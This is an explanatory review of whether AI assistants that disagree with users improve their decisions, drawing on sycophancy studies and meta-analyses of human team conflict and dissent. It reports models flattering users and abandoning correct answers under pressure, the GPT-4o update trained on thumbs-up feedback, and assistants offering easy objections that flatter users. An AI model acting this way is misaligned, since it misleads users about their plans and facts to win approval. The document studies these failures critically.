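# Whether AI assistants that disagree with users improve their decisions

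## What it means for an assistant to disagree and for a decision to improve

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People ask them for facts and for opinions on things like a business plan, a quarrel or a job offer. Assistants often side with whoever is asking. Some researchers would like them to push back more, meaning to disagree with or criticize what the user believes or plans. Experiments can test whether pushback helps people decide better, but they are easy to misread because an assistant can disagree in several ways and a decision can be good in several senses.

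Suppose a user tells an assistant that she wants to invest her savings in a friend's new restaurant, and pastes in the draft agreement. The assistant might say that the plan is wonderful and her friend is lucky to have her, or that the plan is naive and she should drop it. It might say that the friendship clearly means a lot to her, but that she still shouldn't invest. Or it might point out, without judging the plan, that the agreement makes her a general partner, so if the restaurant fails, its creditors can claim her house as well as her savings.

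Stance is whether the assistant sides with or against the user, and tone is how warmly or coldly it does so. The two replies that tell her not to invest have the same stance but opposite tones, while the flattering reply and the kind refusal are both warm but take opposite stances. The reply about the partnership agreement takes no stance, but it's the only one that contains something she didn't know. If a researcher compares a gushing assistant with a curt, critical one, both stance and tone differ, and if the critical one also mentions the creditors, the information differs too. Any of the three could then explain a better decision in the critical group.

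A single reply can't reveal a further difference, between unconditional and informed pushback. "Don't invest" might come from an assistant instructed to oppose the user whatever she says. This pushback is unconditional, and reversing the user's view would expose it, because the same assistant would have argued for the restaurant if she had been leaning against it. Pushback is informed only when the assistant's own assessment differs from the user's, so reversing her view should not change the assessment. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built something close to an assistant that gives informed pushback. They instructed one version of a model, which they named "objective", to judge claims on their merits, to disagree when appropriate, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, but not to be contrarian. Informed pushback can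 still be wrong if the assistant's assessment is wrong.

### Sycophancy and how training produces it

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of being accurate or giving useful criticism. Cheng (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, but uses the word "excessively" in place of the part about accuracy and criticism. The definition needs a qualification of this kind because an assistant does nothing wrong when it agrees with a user who is right.

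The tendency is still common in 2026. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a set of questions about language-processing research. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. The "objective" version, which was given a paragraph of instructions, agreed 54.8% of the time. They also asked factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. The ordinary model's accuracy was 59.6%, and the objective version's was 81.9%. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a similar test by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions that the models had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of the correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The rate also depends on the subject. Willison quotes figures from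 a study of requests for personal guidance by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

An assistant can learn to tell users they are right without anyone intending it. After a model has learned from text, developers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the developer scores them against a set of reward signals, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one of those signals is what users liked, training strengthens whatever users like, and people like hearing that they are right. Cheng describes the result as a perverse incentive for users to rely on assistants that validate them and for developers to keep training assistants to do so.

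The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

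OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company had no test for sycophancy, so it went with the users. Their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because sycophancy consists of seeking approval. OpenAI later said that it had made the wrong decision.

Developers' published guidance now calls for something like informed pushback. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the version released on 29 October 2026, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Under passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it should raise overlooked consequences but leave the decision to the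 user. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and should voice its concerns about a request but respect the user's right to decide. These documents set out aims, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec.

### The proposal for an AI that provokes

Some people want assistants to do more than stop flattering users. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research in Cambridge proposed this in 2024, in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*. The paper starts from a change in office work, where AI increasingly produces the text, code and slides, and people are left to judge and combine the results. An assistant that only helps users continue in the direction they have already chosen doesn't help them with that judgment. Sarkar's alternative is a "provocateur" that criticises the report or email instead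 of writing it, asking where the arguments are weak, what the author has assumed, and whether the work is worth doing at all.

The evidence behind the proposal comes largely from education. Software that periodically asked students critical questions led to lasting improvements in their reading comprehension, and software for mapping arguments helped them write more argumentative essays. Closer to the workplace, Sarkar cites a chatbot critic that led to better ideas in design exercises. None of this evidence concerns whether people make better decisions. Sarkar acknowledges that results from classrooms may not carry over to professionals, that there were no benchmark tasks for evaluating a provocateur, and that nobody knew what kind of provocation to give, or how much. Sarkar adds that a "constant barrage of criticism" would frustrate users, and takes this as a reason to look for forms other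 than chat, such as a map of the arguments for and against a claim.

A bigger problem than frustration may be that opposition can be as mechanical as flattery. *Yes, Boss! The AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second-hand account of researchers who penalised a model for agreeing with users who were wrong, after which it disagreed with everything. If that's right, neither the model's earlier agreement nor its later disagreement depended on whether the user had a point. The blogger Goedecke describes a subtler version, in which the assistant flatters clever people by raising an objection that they can answer by clarifying their idea. They come away feeling that they have survived a rigorous critique, when the objection was an easy one. Goedecke offers this as an observation about current models, not as an experiment, but a count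 of disagreements would miss the failure he describes because it would treat the easy objection as real criticism.

### Why look at human teams

Researchers have spent decades measuring the effects of disagreement between colleagues. They usually separate task conflict, which is disagreement among team members about the content and goals of their work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction such as dislike or a clash of values. Two partners who disagree about whether their restaurant should open for lunch have a task conflict. If one of them thinks the other is lazy, they also have a relationship conflict, which may well be why they can't agree about lunch.

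The distinction suggests that disagreement about the work may be useful and that the friction that comes with it may do the damage. If so, an assistant might supply the useful part alone, because it has no rivalry with the user and no promotion at stake. The team evidence supports this less than one might expect, since conflict usually accompanies worse performance. Team members also often disagree because they know different things, whereas an assistant told to object may know nothing that the user doesn't. And the user may still feel insulted even though the assistant has no personal motives. Predictions drawn from human teams therefore need testing on people who are talking to an assistant.

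### What counts as a better decision

Decision quality is how good a decision is by a standard independent of how anyone felt about making it. The possible standards depend on the decision. Judging whether decisions improve also requires a comparison. For the question of whether to consult an assistant at all, the natural comparison is a no-AI control, a randomly assigned group that decides without talking to an assistant. Without this group, an experiment may show that people decide better with a critical assistant than with a flattering one, but not whether both lead to worse decisions than using no assistant.

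Decisions are easiest to score when the right answer is known, as with a diagnosis that a later test confirmed. A researcher can record the answer each person gives before hearing from the assistant, called the initial judgement, and see whether it changes afterwards. A change from wrong to right is a corrective revision, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful reversal. Accuracy rises only if corrective revisions outnumber harmful reversals.

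Unconditional pushback can have trouble passing this test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 people face a question with two possible answers, and 60 of them start out right. An assistant argues against all of them, and one in five switches. That makes 12 harmful reversals and 8 corrective revisions, so the number who are right falls from 60 to 56. Suppose instead that the assistant has the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the user is right, and argues only when its answer differs from the user's. It challenges 12 of the people who were right and 32 of those who were wrong. If one in five of them switches, about 2 go wrong and about 6 are corrected, so 64 end up right.

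The case for opposing everyone therefore rests on an extra assumption, that people who are right are harder to talk out of their answers. This is plausible, because they may have better reasons for those answers. If only one in ten of them gives way, compared with three in ten of those who were wrong, the assistant that opposes everyone causes 6 harmful reversals and 12 corrective revisions, and 66 people finish with the right answer. Whether people behave like this is an empirical question, and the answer does much to determine whether opposition is useful or harmful.

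Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the investor puts a 70% chance on the restaurant still being open in two years. Her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is open and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it has closed. Someone who says 50% about everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is higher than 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

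One forecast reveals little about a person's judgment, because an event correctly given a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Many forecasts are needed to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. But if 60% of new restaurants last two years, a person who gives every one a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

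The Brier score also shows when pushback helps. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term comes from chance, which no advice can remove. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. So if an assistant's objections lower a forecast by 10 percentage points, they help when it was more than 5 points too high and hurt when it was less than 5 points too high or already too low. Pushback that only makes people less sure of themselves therefore helps those who are overconfident and makes other people's forecasts worse.

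Other choices depend on the person's own values, and these are probably a large share of what people bring to an assistant. The restaurant investment is partly such a choice. The restaurant's chance of survival is a forecast and the liability clause is a matter of fact, but only she can say how much money the friendship is worth to her. She could understand every risk, invest, lose all the money and still have decided well by her own standards. Sarkar makes a related point about a question on how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy, for which "correct" and "incorrect" are not very useful terms.

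Researchers can still look for indirect signs, such as whether she knew about the liability before she signed, or whether she says a year later that she would do it again. Regret by itself is a poor guide, because it depends more on how a bet turned out than on whether it was sensible. Asking her right after the conversation is worse, because she has a fresh impression of the assistant but doesn't yet know how the restaurant will do.

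Perceived rigour is how careful, objective or expert an assistant or a discussion seems to the user. It may go together with decision quality, but an experiment that measures only perceived rigour can't show that it does. In a study of email writing, Naveed and Fain measured users' ratings of an assistant separately from the quality of their emails. Participants drafted an email, got feedback from the assistant, revised the draft and then rated the assistant. A separate model graded the emails without being told which version of the assistant had given the advice.

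## Meta-analyses of conflict and performance in human teams

Management researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether disagreement over the work makes a team perform better or worse. They have surveyed thousands of teams and pooled the results in four meta-analyses. In most of the surveys, team members rate how much disagreement and friction their team has, someone rates or measures the team's performance, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two across teams.

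### How to read the numbers

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. Here it is positive if teams with more conflict tend to perform better, and negative if they tend to perform worse. Survey answers are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so meta-analysts estimate what they would have found with perfect measures. The result is the corrected correlation, written ρ (rho):

ρ = r / √(reliability of the conflict measure × reliability of the performance measure)

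In this formula, r is the observed correlation, and the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't noise. If both reliabilities are .7, an observed correlation of −.14 becomes −.20 after correction.

If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation (ρ) of zero means that 50% of the teams with above-median conflict also perform above the median. That share falls to 47% when ρ is −.10 and to 40% when ρ is −.30. A correlation of −.10 is therefore too weak to notice by watching a few teams, but −.30 is large enough to matter to a manager.

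Meta-analysts report two kinds of interval around the average correlation, ρ. A confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average, and it narrows as studies accumulate. A credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings. If an 80% credibility interval runs from −.5 to .3, the true correlation falls in that range in about 80% of settings, and more studies wouldn't narrow the interval if the correlation does vary that much. Researchers can therefore know the average precisely and still have little idea what to expect in a particular setting.

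### Three averages for task conflict

Early researchers mostly saw conflict as tension that distracted people from their work. In the 1990s Karen Jehn and Allen Amason argued that relationship conflict is harmful but task conflict can help. Jehn reasoned that disagreement about the task makes people examine the issues and their information more carefully. This should help when the work is complex and has no standard solution. On routine work, where a good procedure already exists, arguing would mostly get in the way. By 2000, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict is largely useful.

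De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, tested this idea against 30 studies and compared it with an older explanation, that conflict of any kind takes up mental capacity. In an experiment by Carnevale and Probst, people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly than people who expected no conflict, but those who expected a hostile negotiation thought much less flexibly. On this view, a little conflict stimulates thinking, but more conflict uses up the attention people need for the task.

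The results contradicted Jehn's view. After De Dreu and Weingart removed one outlying study, the average corrected correlation between task conflict and performance was −.23, about the same as for relationship conflict. Jehn's own results were inconsistent, with a correlation of .44 in the data she published in 1994 and −.31 in a later set. The correlation between task conflict and performance was also more negative in teams that made decisions or ran projects than in teams that did routine production, the reverse of what she had predicted.

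Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Jehn published a larger meta-analysis in 2012, which is also a chapter of de Wit's doctoral thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013). It covered 116 studies, 95 of which measured both task conflict and performance. The average correlation between the two was −.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.06 to .04, so task conflict had no detectable relation to performance overall. Relationship conflict was still negatively related to performance, at −.16. When de Wit and colleagues limited the analysis to studies that existed in 2003, they found the same general pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the newer studies had changed the result. Only five of the earlier studies had looked at decision-making teams, for example, compared with 23 by 2012.

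O'Neill and colleagues published a third meta-analysis in 2013 and also found that results varied a great deal between studies. It drew on a single database, and later researchers have relied more on the 2012 meta-analysis.

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) is the newest and largest meta-analysis, covering 268 samples of teams. The average for task conflict was −.09 (confidence interval −.14 to −.04), based on 211 samples with 17,667 teams. The average for relationship conflict was −.28. It was −.33 for process conflict, which is disagreement about who does what and how, and −.38 for status conflict, which is rivalry over rank within the team, though the figure for status conflict comes from only 15 samples.

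The change since 2012 is smaller than it looks, because the two meta-analyses corrected for measurement error differently. De Wit and colleagues used the consistency of people's answers across the questions in a survey. Yuan and colleagues used a stricter measure, how reliably the average of the members' answers distinguishes one team from another, which produces a larger correction. In their *Online Appendix* they repeat the analysis with the older kind of correction and get −.07 for task conflict and −.23 for relationship conflict. Some of the remaining difference must come from the added studies, but the change from −.01 to −.09 for task conflict is not a reversal, since both values are close to zero.

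The spread matters more than either average. The 80% credibility interval for task conflict runs from −.48 to .30. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with that spread, task conflict correlates positively with performance in nearly four settings out of ten. For relationship conflict, whose interval runs from −.61 to .05, the proportion is about one in seven. Jehn was right that the two kinds of conflict differ, but the textbooks were wrong to treat task conflict as generally good. It is more useful to ask what distinguishes the settings where task conflict goes with good performance.

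### Where task conflict looks less harmful

The most consistent finding is that teams that disagree about their work also tend to report personal friction. The average correlation between the two kinds of conflict is .54 in all three of these meta-analyses, but it varies widely between samples. In some samples the teams that argue most about the work are also the most hostile, and in others there is hardly any connection.

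Task conflict has a more negative correlation with team performance in studies where it is strongly correlated with relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation with performance of −.35 in those studies and −.10 in the rest. De Wit and colleagues found the same tendency, as did Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues' regression line predicts a correlation between task conflict and performance of about −.25 in samples where task and relationship conflict correlate at .8, and .07 in samples where they don't correlate at all. Removing relationship conflict therefore seems to remove the harm, which fits the hope that an assistant could supply disagreement without the friction. However, the .07 is too small to distinguish from zero, so these results give little sign that task conflict without friction improves performance.

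De Wit and colleagues point out that this comparison is between studies, not teams. Task conflict looks worse in studies where it tends to occur with relationship conflict, but the comparison can't show that a particular team with a lot of both will do badly.

Seniority also looked like a promising answer in 2012. Task conflict had a correlation with performance of .09 in top management teams, compared with −.21 in teams lower down. De Wit and colleagues suggested that executives might be better at keeping arguments about strategy from becoming personal, since task and relationship conflict were less closely connected in the studies of top teams. With more studies, the gap has mostly disappeared. The *Online Appendix* gives −.09 for top management teams and −.13 for others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results offer little support for having an assistant push back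 more on executives than on other people.

Each meta-analysis has produced a different result on how the effect of task conflict depends on the kind of work. In 2003, task conflict looked harmless in production teams and harmful in the others. In 2012, the kind of work made no clear difference once de Wit and colleagues controlled for other factors. In the newest data, production and service teams have the worst result, at −.30, compared with −.07 for decision-making teams and −.02 for project teams. This latest result matches the prediction from Jehn's argument and rests on far more studies than the first, but the pattern has already reversed once and could do so again.

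The outcome that a study measures matters most when applying this research to AI assistants. Many studies use a general rating of team effectiveness, which can include whether the team met its deadlines and got along with other departments. Only a few measure decision quality. In the 2012 analysis, the regression coefficient for decision quality was .44, with a standard error of .14. This means that the correlation between task conflict and the measured outcome was about .44 higher in studies of decision quality than in studies of overall performance, with other factors held constant. The coefficient is not the correlation between task conflict and decision quality itself.

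Yuan and colleagues found nearly the same gap, .42, between decision quality and general effectiveness. They also report a positive correlation, .19, between task conflict and decision quality itself. But that estimate comes from only 8 of the 211 samples, covering 528 teams, and its confidence interval runs from −.29 to .67. The credibility interval is even wider, from −.58 to .96. So there is fairly good evidence that task conflict looks better for decisions than for general effectiveness, but very weak evidence that it goes with better decisions at all.

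De Wit and colleagues suggest that mood may explain the gap between general ratings and measures of decisions or profits. Arguments may put people in a bad mood, which leads them to rate their team worse on everything, while measures of decisions or profits are less exposed to this bias. If they are right, some of the harm that appears in the general ratings is to how members feel about their team. Judging an assistant by how rigorous it seems raises the same problem, except that the team ratings are probably too negative.

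### What the surveys measure

Most of the studies use questions written by Jehn. Her questions about task conflict include "How often do people in your work group disagree about the work being done?", and those about relationship conflict include "How much friction is present in your work group?" Someone who has had a bad week with colleagues is likely to give a high answer to both, which may be one reason the two kinds of conflict seem to go together so often.

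Kristin Behfar and colleagues published a different set of questions in 2011. According to Yuan and colleagues, these focus on concrete behaviour such as debating and discussing ideas, while Jehn's cover disagreement and conflict in general. In the 180 samples that used Jehn's questions, the average correlation between task conflict and performance is −.10. In the 14 that used Behfar's, it is .17, with a confidence interval from .03 to .32. Task and relationship conflict correlate at about .55 when Jehn's questions are used and at about zero when Behfar's are.

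This could be the best evidence in the literature for useful disagreement, but a team can debate the merits of an idea without anyone opposing it, so high scores may identify teams that discuss things well rather than teams that disagree a lot. The difference between the two sets of questions is also less certain than it first appears. It is significant when Yuan and colleagues use corrected correlations but not when they use the observed ones, and it nearly disappears once they account for other differences between the studies.

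The two sets of questions correspond to different behaviour in an assistant. An assistant that says "I disagree with your plan" does what Jehn's questions measure. One that goes through the arguments for and against the plan, perhaps without ever taking a side, does something closer to what Behfar's measure. If the team results apply to assistants at all, they favour the second one, but they don't show that opposition adds anything.

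The design of the surveys matters as well. In some studies team members rate their own performance, and in others a supervisor rates it or the researchers use an objective measure. Some studies measure conflict and performance at the same time, and others measure performance later. The *Online Appendix* gives averages for each:

| How the study measured performance | Task conflict (ρ) | Relationship conflict (ρ) |
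|---|---|---|
| Rated by the team members | −.24 | −.42 |
| Rated or measured by others | −.06 | −.25 |
| At the same time as conflict | −.13 | −.30 |
| Later than conflict | −.02 | −.25 |

Much of the apparent harm of task conflict comes from weak study designs. When the same people report both conflict and performance, or report both in one sitting, their mood can affect both answers. In studies that wait before measuring performance, the average correlation between task conflict and performance is practically zero. Relationship conflict keeps most of its negative correlation with either design, so the evidence that it harms performance is much stronger than the evidence that task conflict does.

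### Why the correlations can't show cause

Even the better-designed studies in these meta-analyses were observational, and researchers did not randomly assign teams to argue. De Dreu and Weingart note that every study in their analysis measured conflict rather than creating it. Yuan and colleagues counted only conflict that team members reported.

Poor performance may therefore cause conflict, for example by giving a team more to argue about. In *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal*, Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues (2016) found that task conflict tended to turn into relationship conflict when members thought their team was performing badly. So the combination of task and relationship conflict that looks damaging in the meta-analyses may partly result from poor performance. Measuring performance after conflict doesn't fully solve this problem, because a struggling team may argue now and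 still be struggling in six months.

The correlation between task conflict and team performance could be misleading in either direction. Capable and confident people may find it easier to disagree openly, which would make task conflict look more useful than it is. Difficult projects may produce both more debate and worse results, which would make it look less useful. The net effect of these influences can't be determined from the correlation alone.

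Yuan's university was less careful about cause and effect. UIC Business announced the findings in *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, which says that disputes "drain team performance" and that all four kinds of conflict undermine what teams achieve. The findings are compatible with that, but also with teams arguing because they are doing badly.

In 2012, De Wit and colleagues estimated the relation between task conflict and performance with relationship and process conflict held constant. The coefficient became positive, at .15, with a confidence interval from .00 to .29. This result needs care when applied to an assistant that disagrees without causing friction. If arguments about the work cause some of the friction, then holding friction constant removes one of the ways those arguments do harm. The estimate would describe disagreement without its side effects, and only if nothing else explained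 the pattern. De Wit and colleagues also advise caution because the studies behind the estimate vary so much.

Experiments on dissent can show the effects of disagreement because they create it in some groups and not in others. However, the groups are usually made up of strangers who work together for an hour.

### How teams handle disagreement, and what it costs them

The amount of conflict may matter less than what people do about it. DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty (2013), in *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict*, combined 45 studies of how members of 3,218 teams dealt with their differences. Team performance correlated positively with openness, which means stating views directly and welcoming criticism (.33), and with collaborating, which means looking for a solution that everyone can accept (.31). It correlated negatively with avoiding the issue (−.17) and competing (−.23).

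These correlations are several times larger than the one for task conflict. The amounts of task and relationship conflict together explained about 3% of the differences in performance between teams, and how much teams collaborated, competed or avoided conflict explained another 13%. Again, the correlations may not reflect an effect on performance, since it's easier to be open and collaborative in a team that is doing well.

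The description of competing is a reason to worry about assistants that always oppose the user. One survey item measures whether team members are "generally firm in pursuing their sides of the issue". An assistant that gives unconditional pushback does this, because no answer from the user can end its opposition. Informed pushback is closer to openness if the assistant drops an objection once the user has answered it. The team evidence therefore gives some reason to expect the two kinds of pushback to have different effects, even if they produce the same number of disagreements.

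Conflict also harms teams in ways that don't show up in their performance. In the 2012 data, task conflict had almost no correlation with performance, but it correlated negatively with trust within the team (−.45), commitment to the group (−.31) and satisfaction (−.24). Relationship conflict had stronger negative correlations with trust (−.53) and satisfaction (−.54). The correlation between task conflict and trust was negative across nearly the whole range of settings, with a 90% credibility interval from −.78 to −.12.

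de Wit and colleagues caution that these figures may be too high, because the same members usually reported both the conflict and their feelings about it. They also offer an explanation of why disagreement about the work should hurt at all. People tend to take a challenge to their opinion as a judgment of their ability. If a partner says that the menu is too long, the one who wrote it may hear that she is a poor cook.

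If users respond to assistants in the same way, pushback could make them trust an assistant less and give it fewer thumbs up, even if their decisions were no worse or slightly better. A developer who relies on user ratings would see mostly the drop in approval. The user would also be worse off if she stopped listening to an assistant that was usually right.

### What could carry over to a person and an assistant

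The correlations found in teams shouldn't carry over to a person consulting an assistant. Yuan and colleagues warn against applying their results to pairs of people, and cite Shah and colleagues (2021), among others, as part of a growing effort to study conflict at levels other than the whole team. In a larger team, two members can argue while the others watch, take sides or ignore them, and averaging everyone's answers hides this. A user consulting an assistant has no audience and decides alone, so she can't be outvoted. The mechanisms that researchers have proposed to explain the correlations might still apply, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could test.

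Of the ways disagreement might help teams, sharing new information is the most likely to carry over to AI assistants. An argument between colleagues can bring out what each of them knows, and an assistant's objection can likewise supply relevant facts, such as what a general partner is liable for. If the information is what helps, an objection that contains a new fact should produce more corrective revisions than an equally forceful one without it, and the same fact stated neutrally should work about as well as the objection. If opposition itself makes people think harder, as Jehn argued, even an objection with nothing new in it should help.

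Criticism from an AI assistant seems likely to threaten a user's self-image, though less than criticism from a teammate would. She may feel foolish when software finds a hole in her plan, even if nobody she knows sees it. If so, criticism should lower her trust most when it concerns something she is proud of, and a warm tone should reduce that loss even if the assistant's position stays the same. She would also resist the same criticism more if she believed it came from a person whose opinion of her matters to her. An experiment could test this last prediction by giving all participants identical criticism and telling half of them that a human expert wrote it.

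Mental load should affect people working with an assistant in almost the same way as it affects people in human teams, because it depends on how much a person can think about at once, not on who is talking. An assistant can also produce twenty objections in a few seconds, which no colleague would. One or two objections should therefore help more than twenty, especially when the user is short of time. However, the team data don't clearly show that less conflict is better. In the newest meta-analysis, the correlation between task conflict and performance was negative in samples with little conflict on average, and began to rise only where the average passed 2.3 on a five-point scale. This result compares whole samples of teams, so it can't show what happens as one person receives more criticism.

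Status rivalry probably carries over least to AI assistants, because an assistant has no rank to defend. Status conflict had the most negative average of the four kinds of conflict. If rivalry explains much of the harm in teams, disagreement from an assistant should do less damage than the same disagreement from a colleague, unless the user feels the assistant is talking down to her.

Lasting grudges are a less certain case. In the few studies that measured conflict repeatedly, the correlation between relationship conflict and performance became more negative over time, while the one for task conflict didn't change. An assistant that remembers nothing of earlier conversations can't hold a grudge, but the user can, and she can stop using an assistant far more easily than she can leave a business partner. So the damage might be that people stop using the assistant, rather than that they make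 worse decisions. A single-session experiment wouldn't detect this. In a longer one, researchers would have to track who stops using the critical assistant, because if the people it annoys drop out, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is.

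## Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent in human groups

Unlike the team surveys, experiments can show whether disagreement changes how well people decide, because researchers arrange the disagreement before the work begins. They form some groups whose members disagree and others whose members agree, give every group the same problem and compare the answers.

Some experimenters bring together people who hold different views, which produces authentic dissent. Others appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a view whether or not they disagree with it. An assistant instructed to oppose its user resembles a devil's advocate, so it matters whether a devil's advocate helps people as much as someone who actually disagrees.

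### The hidden-profile task

Much of this research uses a puzzle called a hidden profile. The experimenter divides the facts among the members of a group so that each member's share favours a poor option, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students chose a long-haul airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten traits, such as concentrating well for long periods or being a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, with seven good traits and three bad ones. A, B and D each had four good and six bad.

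Each student saw only six traits per candidate. Everyone saw all four of A's good traits, but each member saw a different two of A's six bad ones. The traits of B and D were divided the same way. Everyone saw all three of C's bad traits and the same single good one, and each member also saw two of C's other six good traits.

| | A, B and D (each) | C |
|---|---|---|
| What one member knows | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
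| What the three members know between them | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

A student who relies on her own sheet will therefore probably reject C. In pretests, 9 of 83 students who read one member's sheet chose C, compared with 62 of 71 who saw all the traits.

Groups usually don't solve this by talking, although they should be able to. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups spent most of their time discussing information that all the members already had. Shared facts are more likely to come up because any member can mention them, while a fact that only one member knows comes up only if she mentions it. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own favourite, and in a hidden profile their favourite is usually wrong.

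### Dissent from people who are wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked the students for their preferences before the discussion and used the answers to form the groups. They also gave some groups all the facts from the start.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All members favour the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, but nobody favours C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
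| Members disagree, and one of them favours C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Dissent helped even when every member initially preferred a wrong candidate. Groups that agreed from the start talked for about 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, and one of them only compared preferences and picked the candidate everyone liked. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts. They were also less prone to repeat facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's favourite. While arguing about the other candidates they said more about C, the right choice, and this statistically accounted for their better results. A student who wrongly preferred B could still help the group, because disagreeing with her gave the others a reason to mention facts that favoured C.

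The evidence that wrong dissent helps is weaker than the table may suggest. If wrong dissent made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would still arise by chance about 4% of the time, and roughly three quarters of the groups with wrong dissent still chose badly. Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit when they introduced this type of task in 1985. In their study, 12% of the groups given conflicting information succeeded, compared with 24% of those whose information favoured the same wrong option. But they tried to create disagreement only through the facts they handed out, and at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences.

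Having a member who favoured C made a larger difference, but the cause is harder to determine because the researchers couldn't assign anyone to prefer C. The few students who preferred it, even though their sheet made it look worst, may have differed from the others in ways that also made them good at the task.

The groups that had all the facts did best, without any arranged dissent. In this task, disagreement seems to have helped mainly by getting people to share what they knew. A user talking to an assistant has no colleagues who hold the missing facts, so any new facts have to come from the assistant unless she looks them up. A mistaken objection might still prompt her to look something up or reconsider something she already knows.

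The design also makes it hard to measure the harm that dissent can do. In every group with divided information, at least two of the three members started out favouring the wrong candidate, so few members could switch from the right candidate to the wrong one. To measure that harm, the researchers would have needed groups in which most members were right and someone argued against them.

### Appointing someone to disagree

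A group can be wrong without having any authentic dissenters, so management researchers have tested ways of producing disagreement on demand. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a plan and its assumptions without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup starts from opposite assumptions and builds a rival plan, and the two sides debate before the group settles on a recommendation. Suppose a restaurant's owners want to open for lunch because there are offices nearby. A devil's advocate might ask whether the office workers have time for a sit-down meal. In a dialectical inquiry, one of the owners would assume the workers don't have time and work out a plan for opening only in the evening.

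Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on both methods found, according to De Dreu and Weingart, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk describe past research as showing that groups perform better with either method than with approaches that rely on expert advice and involve no conflict. This comparison suggests that hearing a plan criticised is better than taking a recommendation without criticism, but not that criticism is better than other uses of the same time, such as gathering more information.

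In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry against a tougher comparison, consensus, in which members discuss the problem freely until they agree. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations than consensus groups, and based them on better assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept the group's decision.

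It is still unclear which of the two methods works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task, although the devil's advocate groups took longer. Such planning tasks have no answer key, so which result is "better" depends on the raters' opinion.

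It's also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that both methods give the discussion a structure it would otherwise lack. Someone has to work out what the plan assumes, and someone else has to respond. An assistant that asked the owners what they were assuming about the office workers, without opposing the plan, might help them just as much. Experiments that compare a devil's advocate only with free discussion can't rule this out.

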